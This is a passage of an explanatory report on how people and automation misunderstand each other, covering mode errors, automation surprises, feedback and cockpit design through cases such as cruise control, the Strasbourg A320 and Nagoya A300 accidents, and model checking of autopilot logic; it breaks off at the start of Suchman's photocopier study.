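# How people and automation misunderstand each other, and why the problem persists

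## What it means for people and automation to misunderstand each other

Automation is a machine or program that carries out a task, or part of one, that a person did or could do. It steers airliners, holds cars at a set speed, runs the routine work of power stations and paper mills and, in the form of AI assistants, writes text and code. A person, the operator, usually remains responsible for the result. The operator may be a pilot, a driver, a nurse or the user of an AI assistant, and needs a fair idea of what the automation is doing and will do next. The automation works from an often crude representation of what the operator wants, notices and can do. Either the operator's understanding or the automation's representation can be wrong. Researchers and accident investigators have reported both kinds of problem since the 1970s, at first mainly in aviation and control rooms and later in cars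 and software.

Confusing two kinds of cruise control is a simple case of a person misunderstanding a machine. Plain cruise control holds a set speed, while adaptive cruise control also slows the car when there is slower traffic ahead. The same car may offer both. *History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019) describes a driver who believes that the adaptive version is on when the plain one is. The driver waits for the car to slow down behind another vehicle, but it keeps its speed, and the two vehicles may collide even though nothing in the car has broken.

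Automation can misunderstand people in equally ordinary ways. In his lecture *Cautious Cars, Cranky Kitchens, Demanding Devices*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described a Lexus with a camera pointed at the driver. It warned the driver when a collision was possible and the driver was not facing forward. But the camera registered only the direction of the head, so a driver facing forward but looking down at a phone would have counted as attentive. A car that checks only for a hand on the wheel has the same weakness, since a driver can daydream while holding it.

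### Supervisory control, mental models and modes

In both cases the person no longer controls the process by hand. The driver sets a goal for the automation, watches it and steps in when needed. Engineers call this supervisory control. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on military uses of AI in the US, notes that Roethlisberger and Dickson used the term in 1934 for the division of work among people in a production team. By 1976 Sheridan and Johannsen were applying it to people and machines. Their supervisor sets the overall goals, checks that operations are normal, and diagnoses the problem and intervenes when they are not.

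Supervision changes what a person can know about the process. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, explained this through the control loop, in which a controller compares the actual state of a process with the desired state and corrects the difference. Someone controlling a process by hand is part of the loop and learns about the process by correcting it. A supervisor has to learn the same things from displays, which may not show them. Norman cited Zuboff's study of a modern paper mill, where operators had once roamed the floor and could smell, hear and feel the process. Now they sat above it in an air-conditioned glass room, and their meters did not give them the same information.

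A supervisor relies on a mental model, a set of beliefs about how the automation works and what it will do next. According to the National Academies' *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a person can "run" such a model to try out an action mentally before choosing it. This takes more than knowing which buttons to press. The report describes users of a university computer system who printed their files by typing long, nearly nonsensical strings they had memorised. Such users can print, but they cannot explain an odd result or work out what to do in a new situation, which a supervisor needs to be able to do.

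*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) explains how a sensible person can easily form a wrong mental model of a system. The designer has one conception of the system, which Norman called the design model, and the user forms another, the user's model. The user has no direct access to the design model, so has to build a model from the system image, which is everything the user actually encounters, including knobs, displays, manuals and error messages. If the system image is misleading, the user's model will be wrong.

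Norman's own refrigerator had one control labelled "freezer" and another labelled "fresh food", which suggested that each compartment had its own thermostat. But the two controls interacted, and according to the instructions the temperatures needed 24 hours to settle, which made it hard to connect a result with its cause. Norman suspected that the machine had a single thermostat and cooling unit, and that one of the controls only divided the cold air between the compartments. Explaining this to owners would probably have made the controls usable. He thought a clear system image was easiest to achieve for specialised tools such as spreadsheets, and perhaps impossible for general-purpose systems with an almost unlimited range of users. Today's AI assistants are general-purpose systems of this kind.

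Automation's counterpart to the mental model is its operator model, the set of assumptions and inferences about the operator's goals, attention and ability that are built into its design or drawn from its inputs and sensors. Designers fix some of this model in advance because they design for a typical user. The rest can form during use. Norman remarked in a footnote that an intelligent program might construct a model of the person interacting with it. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, reported a similar capability in the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, then entering service. In certain phases of flight, the aircraft attempted to infer its pilots' intentions and adjusted aircraft and engine settings to fit the recommended procedures.

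A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to an input or event. Plain and adaptive cruise control are two modes, and the driver who confused them made a mode error, meaning that he acted correctly for a mode that was not active. Modes also affect what a signal means. Some part of a power station is always under repair or modification, so an alarm may indicate a real problem or, as Janssen and colleagues point out, a condition that the operators should expect.

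### A requirement in both directions

Charles Billings worked at NASA's Ames Research Center and had spent 35 years observing and working with pilots, air traffic controllers and manufacturers. His 1991 report turned this mutual dependence into principles for the design of cockpits. He began from the pilot's ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight and concluded that the human operator must be in command. Six further principles follow, in this order:

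1. To command effectively, the operator must be involved, whether by controlling the aircraft directly or by managing the people and machines that do.
2. To be involved, the operator must be informed. Involvement without a continuing flow of information about the state and progress of the flight becomes, in Billings's word, "random".
3. The operator must be able to monitor the automation, both to stay on top of the situation and because automation is fallible. Flight-critical computers in particular tend to fail in ways and at times that nobody predicted.
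4. The automation must be predictable. A pilot judges its performance against an internal model of its normal behaviour, and can quickly recognise a failure only if that behaviour is regular.
5. The automation must also be able to monitor the operator, since people are fallible too and their failures can be just as hard to predict.
6. Each element of the system must know the others' intent. A monitor who does not know what the other party is trying to accomplish cannot tell a mistake from a plan.

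The requirements up to and including predictability concern what the pilot needs to know about the machine. Another requirement is that the automation monitor the pilot. The requirement that intent be known applies to everyone involved, including controllers who monitor aircraft and pilots who monitor air traffic control.

Billings argued for the principles from responsibility and experience, and did not test them by experiment. He called his presentation didactic and many of its elements arguable. The principles also assume that a person keeps an important role, because "human-centered" automation excludes fully autonomous systems by definition. Accident rates in US air transport had stayed level or fallen during ten years of highly automated two-pilot aircraft, and Billings did not claim that automation had made flying more dangerous overall. He worried about a new class of accident that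 arose from the interaction between crews and automation and that better design might prevent.

Later researchers still held that people and automation each need to understand the other. In work on teams of people and autonomous systems, summarised by the National Academies, NASA called for two-way communication about goals and reasons, automation that shows what it is doing and why, and interfaces that let the operator direct the division of tasks. Monitoring of the operator has also moved from research into law, at least on the road. *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) reports that the European Union now requires a camera that watches the driver.

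Janssen and colleagues state most directly that people and automation must each understand the other. They reviewed fifty years of a leading journal on human-computer interaction, in which a keyword search found 218 papers on automation. They then considered how a person and a machine could be partners in a task, since at present the machine often takes over and calls for help only in an emergency. They write that success will rely on the system's ability to assess the human's state and understanding, and on the human's ability to understand how the system functions. This is a judgement about where research should go, and they did not measure it. It adds a requirement missing from Billings's list, because a machine that assesses the operator's *understanding* needs an operator model that includes the operator's mental model. For example, a car would register both that its driver was awake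 and that he had the wrong cruise control in mind.

### What "understand" means when said of a machine

In this report, a machine understands a person if its inputs, sensors and built-in assumptions represent that person correctly, which is a narrower meaning than the word has between people. Brake assist, another example from Norman's lecture, shows how little this can involve. Most drivers in an emergency do not press the brake as far as it will go. Engineers therefore built cars that measure how fast the driver applies the brake and, if the movement is fast enough, treat it as a request for full braking. This single measurement correctly represents the intention of a driver who is about to hit something, but misrepresents that of a driver who pressed the pedal quickly for a lesser reason.

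One could object that only the designer has misunderstood anything in such a case. *Donald Norman on the design of intelligent machines*, a blog post about another of Norman's talks, gives his main thesis as that the intelligence in "intelligent" devices belongs to the designer. If so, the devices' mistakes are also the designer's. Norman's lecture makes a similar point about Porsche's stability control, which drivers can switch off but which comes back on if they brake too abruptly. He attributes that decision to some engineer in Stuttgart who concluded that a person who brakes like that is a worse driver than he thinks.

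The objection is right about responsibility, and it helps anyone who wants the fault repaired. But whoever made the error, it appears in the machine's behaviour, and the operator has to deal with it there. The engineer has never met this driver, and what he believes about abrupt braking may even be true of most people. In that case, the only false judgement is the one the car's software makes about one driver on one afternoon. When a program builds its model of a user while it runs, perhaps no designer ever held the mistaken belief.

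The National Academies committee reasoned similarly about the word "teammate". Ben Shneiderman had argued that the word would mislead users about what AI systems can deliver. The committee kept it because it thought the important question was what each team member, of any type, must do, know and contribute. "Misunderstanding" can be used in the same functional sense, without claiming that the machine has a mind.

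### Malfunctions and misread roads

Some of the accidents in Billings's report involved malfunctions. When a Northwest MD-82 crashed at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas, the devices that should have warned the crews of a wrong takeoff configuration did not work. In two other cases, an Aeromexico DC-10 leaving Frankfurt and an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore, the automation worked as designed, but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. A malfunction can still expose a misunderstanding. Procedure required the Detroit and Dallas crews to check the configuration themselves, and apparently they did not. Incident reports suggested to Billings that pilots had come to treat such warnings as their first line of defence, though designers meant them as the second.

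Automation can also misread the physical world while representing its operator correctly. Early adaptive cruise control did not register pedestrians, stop signs or red lights, so a car that followed the vehicle ahead through a red light had misread the road. By contrast, a friend of Norman's had been driving in slow traffic near San Diego for some time with adaptive cruise control on when he took his exit. With no vehicle ahead, the car accelerated to highway speed on the ramp. Its sensor had correctly detected an empty road, but the car had no representation of a driver who was leaving the highway and wanted to slow down. The driver had forgotten that the system was on, so he and the car misunderstood each other at the same time.

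Real accidents are seldom so easy to classify. In February and March 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free mode, struck stationary vehicles at highway speed and killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, explains in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) that such systems steer and control speed, while the driver monitors the surroundings and detects hazards. Ford responded, in a statement published by ArcaMax, that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures, which would rule out malfunction.

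The lack of any automatic braking was separate from a problem with the driver monitoring, which investigators found let glances away from the road go unnoticed (CNN, 2026). They also found that the Philadelphia driver, who was intoxicated and using a phone, was relying too much on the automation. The driver's intoxication makes it hard to say how much misunderstanding contributed. In its letter to the US transportation secretary, the NTSB (2026) listed both alcohol-impaired driving and the limits of driver monitoring among the safety issues.

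### Four consequences

The same kinds of problems can arise whether people misunderstand automation or automation misunderstands people. In an automation surprise, the automation does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Overreliance means depending on automation more than its reliability and the consequences of its errors justify. An operator who loses situation awareness no longer perceives what matters, understands it or anticipates what comes next. Distrust can lead to disuse, in which people ignore or switch off automation that would have helped them.

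| Consequence | The person misunderstands the automation | The automation misjudges the person |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | A driver expects the car to slow down behind other traffic, but only plain cruise control is on. | Adaptive cruise control accelerates on an exit ramp, where the driver wants to slow down. |
| Overreliance | Pilots treat a takeoff warning as their main check, although Billings notes that designers meant it as a backup. | BlueCruise's monitoring misses a driver's glances away from the road, and the driver goes on depending on the system. |
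| Loss of situation awareness | In a 1985 case that Norman describes, the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 compensates for an engine losing power. The crew does not grasp the problem until the autopilot reaches its limit and the aircraft rolls into a dive. | A Porsche's software takes abrupt braking as a sign that the driver needs help and silently turns stability control back on. The driver no longer knows how the car will respond. |
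| Distrust | Untrained users, as Janssen and colleagues warn, bring wrong expectations of what the automation can do and may stop using it. | A navigation system gives its owner no say in the choice of route. The owner, a friend of Norman's, never uses it. |

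## Mode errors and automation surprises

A driver who mistakes plain cruise control for adaptive cruise control makes the simplest kind of mode error, because the car stays in the mode he selected and he only has to know which one that is. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a household equivalent, a remote control that can operate a television, stereo, video recorder or cable box. Someone watching a film presses "mute" when the phone rings, but nothing happens because the remote is still set to the video recorder. Its buttons do not stay down and it has no display, so he has to remember which device he last selected.

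Aircraft automation can change modes without a command from the pilot. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the flight management system, the computers and controls that can steer an airliner along a programmed route from takeoff to landing. It changes mode when the pilot instructs it to, but also when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or its speed drifts outside a safe range. The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson called these uncommanded changes indirect mode transitions. A pilot who has missed one can get into trouble by doing nothing, whereas the user of the remote control has to press something before anything goes wrong.

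*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes one such case from a Boeing 737-700 captain's report to NASA in December 2007. The aircraft flew through another aircraft's wake while turning to an assigned heading of 325 degrees. After the disturbance, the system had switched from the mode that follows the selected heading to one that follows the pilot's movements of the control wheel. Neither pilot noticed, and a controller had to alert them. They were about 70 degrees off course by the end.

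### How a surprise develops

The crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore, one of the accidents on Billings's list, shows how an ordinary input can trigger an unexpected mode. In the A320's "open descent" mode, the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the selected speed by lowering the nose, regardless of any altitude limits in the programmed route. A pilot can select this mode deliberately by pulling the altitude knob, but it also comes on if he dials in a lower altitude while the aircraft is within 200 feet of the one he set before. Sarter and Woods infer that the Bangalore pilot did not know he was that close, so he would have had no reason to expect a mode change or look for one. The crew did not discover what had happened until ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

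Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, identified a general sequence of events from surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. After a wrong input or an indirect transition, the automation is set to do something different from what the crew thinks. The displays usually contain evidence of the mismatch, but crews seldom notice it until the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may not have enough time to correct it.

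Woods and Sarter thought surprises were most likely when three conditions coincided: the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the operator's mental model has a gap, and feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next is weak. It makes sense that the conditions need to coincide, because a pilot who knows about a transition can watch for it, and a good display may alert one who doesn't. The conditions aren't specific to aircraft, and Woods and Sarter saw the same patterns among physicians using computer-based equipment in critical care. An AI agent that carries out many steps from a single request meets the first condition by design.

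Pilots' questions show the same gap. Earl Wiener, who surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in the 1980s, found that the most common questions in highly automated cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Woods and Sarter added "How did I get into this mode?" They also reported complaints from pilots who knew there was some way to make the system do what they wanted but could not find it, or who wanted to stop it from doing something or from interrupting them when they were busy. One pilot said that changes could "creep in" unless you stared at it.

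### One autopilot as two state machines

During a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) recounts one captain's climb. He was level at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared him to climb to 5,000. He set the new altitude, which armed the altitude capture, a function that ends the climb at the selected height, and chose a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot automatically changed to a mode for levelling off smoothly. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. As the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and it levelled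 off at about 5,500 feet.

The capture had armed, but his own adjustment had cancelled it. To see why, one can model both the autopilot and the pilot's beliefs about it as state machines, which list the possible states and the events that lead from one to another. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) gives the pilot's version three states: holding an altitude, capture active, or neither. In this version, choosing a climb mode affects only how the aircraft climbs. An active capture lasts until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, unless the pilot cancels it with the capture button or presses altitude hold.

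The autopilot's version has a fourth state, levelling off, which it enters by itself near the target altitude. On entering it, the autopilot disarms the capture, since the levelling-off mode now does that job. If the pilot then selects a climb mode, he takes the aircraft out of levelling off, and nothing remains to stop the climb. The shortest route to the surprise has four events:

| Event | The autopilot | The pilot's model |
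|---|---|---|
| The pilot selects vertical speed. | It climbs without a limit. | The climb has no limit. |
| The pilot arms altitude capture. | It will stop at 5,000 feet. | The climb will stop at 5,000 feet. |
| The aircraft nears 5,000 feet. | It starts levelling off and disarms the capture. | Nothing has changed, and the capture is still active. |
| The pilot selects vertical speed again. | It leaves the levelling-off mode and climbs without a limit. | The climb will still stop at 5,000 feet. |

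The pilot's model already lacks a state at the third event, but this does no harm yet because both versions predict that the aircraft will stop at 5,000 feet. A mental model is supposed to leave out detail the operator does not need. Their predictions differ only when the pilot touches the vertical-speed control.

Rushby found the sequence automatically by model checking, a technique from hardware design in which a program checks every possible order of events. He described both machines in the model checker Murphi and specified that they should always agree on whether the aircraft would capture its altitude. Murphi reported a violation in 0.24 seconds.

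The method revealed more when Rushby tried to repair the design. Leveson and Palmer had examined this autopilot by hand and proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. With that change in place, Murphi found a discrepancy they had not reported. If the pilot pressed altitude hold during the climb, the autopilot disarmed the capture while the pilot's model kept it active. After Rushby corrected this, Murphi found another discrepancy. Pressing the capture button a second time during levelling off cancelled the capture in the pilot's model, but the aircraft continued to level off. The autopilot and the pilot's model matched in every reachable state only after he made the button ineffective in that phase.

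A test pilot in a simulator can try only a small fraction of such sequences. Other researchers have since extended the approach. According to Rosenkrans, a team from NASA and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins analysed a simplified flight guidance system for a regional jet and found hidden modes and pilot inputs that the system ignored. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined model checking with simulations of pilots and aircraft over time.

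Model checking has limits. Nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, so Rushby based the one he used on plausible assumptions. The program did not check for surprises that other false beliefs would cause. Rushby also did not know how closely his description of the autopilot matched the real one. The result shows that a sequence is possible, but not how often it happens. Rushby notes that the method does not cover surprises caused by overloaded attention or by failing to recall the right model.

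His test of a display shows how much this can matter. He added to the model a forgetful pilot and a light that was on whenever the capture was armed, and had the pilot check the light before every action. The program found no surprises after any of the pilot's actions, but the model treated looking and acting as a single step. UC San Diego's *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event* records that the captain in the simulator looked at the altimeter and the mode display before he reached for the wheel. The mode changed while he was reaching. A tenth of a second is too short for anyone to notice a change and stop, so changing the logic would have saved him, but a light probably would not have.

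In other cases the operator may understand the machine perfectly and still be unable to predict it. Degani once set his cruise control at 40 miles an hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for some ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. On the exit ramp he took his foot off the pedal. The car slowed as he expected until just below 40, when the cruise control took over again and the car surged into an empty intersection. Andre and Degani modelled the system and found that the controls looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was engaged and temporarily overridden. A driver who knew every rule of the system but did not remember his last setting could not have predicted what would happen when he released the pedal.

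In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro separates surprises caused by inadequate mental models from those caused by inadequate information about the automation's state, and argues that no single remedy can deal with both. Degani needed an indicator, and the captain in the simulator needed an autopilot that did not cancel his capture. Training would suit a pilot who does not know that a transition exists.

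### What pilots knew about their own aircraft

To find out how common such gaps were among working pilots, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of one airline who flew the Boeing 737-300, and 135 replied. Of these, 67 percent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 22 percent disagreed. Forty-five percent agreed that they still did not understand some modes and features of the flight management system.

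Earlier experience made less difference to whether pilots reported surprises than to whether they reported modes they did not understand. Among the 104 respondents who had never flown another "glass cockpit" aircraft, one with computer displays and a flight management system, 72 percent reported surprises and 54 percent reported such modes. Among the 19 who had, the figures were 42 and 11 percent. The second group is small, but the pattern is suggestive because these pilots seldom thought they lacked knowledge, yet were often surprised.

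Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and the questionnaire asked for detailed accounts of surprising incidents, so pilots who had been surprised had more reason to answer. If none of the pilots who didn't reply had ever been surprised, the true share would be about 10 percent. In Wiener's survey of Boeing 757 pilots, about 55 percent of those with more than a year on the aircraft said that it still surprised them, which offers some support for a higher figure. But those pilots were volunteers too, so the percentages from both surveys are weak evidence of how many pilots had trouble.

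In 28 reports, pilots described mode transitions they had not commanded. Most often the system had switched out of vertical-speed mode because the climb or descent was too steep to keep the airspeed in range, and the rate of climb or descent then changed dramatically. Another 38 reports concerned the logic of the mode that calculates the vertical path. In one of them, a controller had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. At the displayed point of descent, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the computer's path. Fifty-four reports described data entries that the system rejected, largely because three versions of its software were in use at once.

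For their experiment, Sarter and Woods designed a flight around the problems they had found through the survey and by observing pilots in training. Twenty pilots each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen were experienced, with an average of about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control. At quiet moments, the pilots had to say what the automation would do next, or how they would deal with an event that the simulation did not include.

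Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine jobs such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse with unusual events. When asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 left out the necessary step of disconnecting the autothrottle, which otherwise pushes the throttles forward again below 64 knots after the pilot has pulled them back. One of the four who answered correctly believed that disconnecting it was standard procedure and did not know the reason. Five pilots could name both main indications that appear on the display during takeoff, 12 could name one, and three could name neither. Seven did not know any way to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the landing beams. Pilots might have to do this immediately if a controller ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft.

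Experience helped with some tasks. After entering a new target, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage the mode that would fly to it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed substantially on only three of the scenario's other tasks. Several participants were surprised by the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Normal flights seldom expose such gaps, because pilots can get by with a few familiar modes.

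The researchers had deliberately picked difficult points, and the pilots answered a question about the aborted takeoff rather than flying it. Two pilots argued that they would simply have held the throttles back by hand. The 16 out of 20 is therefore not an error rate for real takeoffs, but it does show that qualified pilots who handled the routine work well could lack knowledge they would need within seconds.

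### The descent into Strasbourg

After dark on 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 with 96 people on board approached Strasbourg on instruments, according to the BEA, the French accident investigator. On the A320's control panel, pilots entered the angle of descent and the vertical speed in the same window, and the active mode determined which one the number set. "-3.3" meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, and "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute.

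At a ground speed of 140 knots, which is ordinary for an approach, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree slope descends about 820 feet a minute. A descent of 3,300 feet a minute is four times as fast and, at the same ground speed, makes a slope of about 13 degrees. Even at 165 knots, an aircraft on the 3.3-degree slope would descend less than 1,000 feet a minute.

Distances recorded in RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* support the same conclusion without any assumption about speed. The aircraft began its descent from 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon, and hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, 9 nautical miles from the beacon. It lost 2,380 feet over those two miles. On a 3.3-degree slope it would have lost about 700 feet and been at 4,300 feet, the normal height for that point.

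The Strasbourg accident has become a standard example of a mode error, but the investigators did not prove that it was one. According to the summary of their findings in the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the cockpit conversation indicated that the crew intended a descent of 3.3 degrees. The crew may have selected vertical speed by mistake, but this was "not conclusively established". The conclusions in the Aviation Safety Network database also leave open the possibility that the control panel failed. A website quoted by Rosenkrans, however, presents the crew's mistaken belief about the mode as the accident report's finding.

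The Commission of Investigation found fault with the design without settling the cause. It recommended that the panel show the two kinds of target in unambiguous units. It also wanted the target to appear on the main flight display, where pilots were taught to check the result of an instruction. If the crew did choose the wrong mode, the automation would have followed their instruction exactly, so this was not an indirect transition.

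### Norman's case for feedback

In 1989 Norman argued that such accidents happened because automation did its work without keeping people informed, and that automation itself was wrongly blamed. His main example was a China Airlines 747. In 1985 its autopilot masked a slow loss of engine power until it could correct no further. The crew then had no time to work out the cause, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet and was severely damaged before they recovered control.

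Norman asked his readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. For the captain, the flying is automated either way. But a first officer who had to apply more and more correction would probably have mentioned it and wondered aloud why, and the captain would have looked for the cause long before the aircraft reached its limit.

He supported the comparison with a fuel leak that a crew reported in 1987. The autopilot had been compensating for the growing imbalance between the wings without alerting the crew. The flight engineer noticed an odd reading on a fuel gauge and mentioned it without knowing what it meant. His remark prompted the captain to send him to look out of a cabin window. The captain then noticed that the control wheel was turned to one side and had the first officer disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll, which confirmed the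 imbalance.

In both cases, however, the information was already in the cockpit. These autopilots physically moved the pilots' own controls, so anyone who looked at the wheel could have seen it turning. Norman conceded this. He also took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, where the flight engineer missed the position of the wheel even though he had read the original report. On reflection, the researchers thought the wheel's position was not a very noticeable cue. "Missing feedback" here therefore means that the crews lacked a signal to draw their attention to a slow change while they were busy with other things.

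In their experiment, Sarter and Woods cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, which made the corresponding markers vanish from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the instrument. Sarter and Woods did not time the delay precisely. A blank space is easy to miss, and the captain who flew through 5,000 feet also had only a blank window to show him that altitude capture was no longer armed.

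Norman's comparison also assumes a first officer who speaks up, but another of his cases shows that human colleagues don't always give good feedback. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated. The first officer remarked that they were too low and got no reply, but this captain hardly ever replied, so the first officer couldn't tell from the silence that anything was wrong. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman himself used the Cape Cod crash to show that poor communication is dangerous even without automation. His comparison of autopilot and first officer was a thought experiment, and at the time he was still planning a formal test.

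He also admitted that nobody knew how to build a machine that commented on its work as a good colleague does. Attempts until then had either told people too little or irritated them like a "back-seat driver". AI agents have removed one obstacle, because they can describe what they are doing in ordinary language. But a running commentary can still be too long to read or omit the step that matters, which puts its user in much the same position as a crew beside a slowly turning wheel.

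### Displays, training and fewer modes

Ordinary highlighting has done a poor job of making mode changes more noticeable. Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes even though a green box appeared briefly around each new mode on the main display. Rosenkrans also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers induced vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The displays indicated each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots still strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

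These results make it doubtful that more visual highlighting of modes would help much. Yet in its 2006 guidance on autopilot design, the FAA still suggests boxing or flashing a newly engaged mode, for example for ten seconds. Its advice on sound is closer to what Norman wanted. It says an alert may be warranted when the autopilot has to hold a sustained correction or nears the limit of what it can correct, for instance because of a fuel imbalance or uneven thrust. Some specialists call this "bark before bite". Such a warning would have suited both the China Airlines 747 and the leaking aircraft, since it tells the crew about the correction while the autopilot can still hold it.

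Reducing the number of modes would leave pilots with less to track. In 2004, a typical airliner had about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical path. Boeing designers proposed a system with seven modes to cover everything from taxiing to landing, with labels such as "climb" and "left turn" that describe what the aircraft is doing. Rosenkrans describes the proposal but reports no trial comparing pilots' errors in the old and new designs.

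The case for training has a similar weakness. Sarter and Woods found that pilots could often recite a rule about the automation and then fail to apply it in flight, so they recommended that pilots practice managing transitions throughout their careers. Their experienced pilots forgot to engage modes less often than the trainees, which suggests that practice helps. But the two groups also differed in total flying time, and nobody had assigned pilots at random to different kinds of training. Airlines also had reasons to provide less training than this. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that learning the system took more time than was available, and that they relied on teaching pilots recipes more than anyone liked.

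The evidence that mode changes go unnoticed is much stronger than the evidence for any particular solution. A convincing test would put comparable pilots through the same unexpected mode changes with different displays, mode structures or training, and count how many they missed. In 1993 Sarter and Woods wrote that researchers had barely begun the work needed to give designers practical advice. The industry still treated the problem as unsolved in late 2005, when the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) set up a group to review the data on mode confusion, which an earlier team had identified as a factor in several major accidents. The best-known accident of this kind, at Nagoya in 1994, also involved an autopilot and a crew working against each other.

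## Automation that misreads what the person wants

The crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was trying to land at Nagoya while the autopilot was in a mode for climbing away from the runway. The first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to lower the nose, about as clear a sign of intention as a pilot can give through the controls, but the autopilot trimmed the nose up.

A machine has to infer what a person wants from button presses, words or forces on a control, using rules that somebody wrote or that it learned from examples. Those rules may not cover a signal that seems obvious to the person. The machine may also keep to a goal it selected earlier and treat whatever the person does next as part of pursuing that goal or as interference with it.

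### The approach to Nagoya

On the evening of 26 April 1994, the first officer was flying the approach by hand. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission (1996) set out what followed, and the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* adds some detail:

1. As the aircraft descended through 1,000 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles. A go-around is an abandoned landing, so the system switched its guidance to a climb and increased thrust. The aircraft rose above the path to the runway.
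2. He pushed the control wheel forward to get back down to the path.
3. The crew engaged the autopilots, with go-around mode still active.
4. On the captain's instructions, the first officer continued to push. The autopilot moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, all the way to its nose-up position.
5. The crew carried on with the approach, unaware of how far out of trim the aircraft was. The wings met the air at a steeper and steeper angle until an automatic protection called "alpha floor" came on, and the nose rose further. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

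Of the 271 people on board, 264 died, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

In terms of Norman's control loop, the autopilot's desired state was a climb, because go-around mode was active. A pilot's push and a downdraught both take an aircraft below its intended path, and the loop responds to both with more nose-up trim. It did not register that the push came from the person whose wishes the mode was supposed to carry out. To change the goal, the crew had to leave the mode or disconnect the autopilot. FlightGlobal reported that they tried to overpower the autopilot instead.

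So the system treated an accidental lever movement as a decision by the crew, and their deliberate, continuing push as a disturbance. Oregon State University's *The Nagoya A300 Accident* presents the crash as a conflict in goals between the crew and the automation. Neither had the information to recognise the conflict, because the crew did not know what the stabiliser was doing and the autopilot had no representation of the crew's intention to land. Billings's principle that each party must know the other's intent was therefore not met on either side.

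According to FlightGlobal, the commission criticised the design of the flight-control computers as well as the pilots' errors and the airline's poor training. There is some reason for an autopilot to stay engaged when a pilot touches the wheel, since an accidental nudge could otherwise disconnect it close to the ground. But designers could have used force and duration to distinguish a brief nudge from this push, which continued while the stabiliser travelled to its limit. Trim that worked against the pilots' efforts was also a factor in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

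### What a photocopier could detect

Nine years before Nagoya, Suchman (1985), an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, explained in *Plans and Situated Actions* how a machine designed around people's purposes could still fail to track those purposes. She filmed first-time users of a large photocopier with a built-in help system. Earlier users had complained that the copier was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers.

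Copying ought to be an easy case for a machine that has to infer what a user wants, because the copier's functions limit the possible goals and the steps have a partly fixed order. The help system asked users about their originals and the copies they needed, matched the answers to a type of job, and displayed a plan for that job as on-screen instructions. Each screen ended with an action the copier could detect, such as closing a cover, and that action brought up the next screen. The designers assumed that anyone following the instructions was carrying out the plan.

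To compare the two sides, Suchman transcribed her videotapes into four columns. They separated what the users did out of the machine's sight, what the machine could detect, what it showed them in return, and the designers' reason for showing it. In one successful session, two people worked together to copy a bound document:

| What the machine could not detect | What it detected | What the users saw | The designers' rationale |
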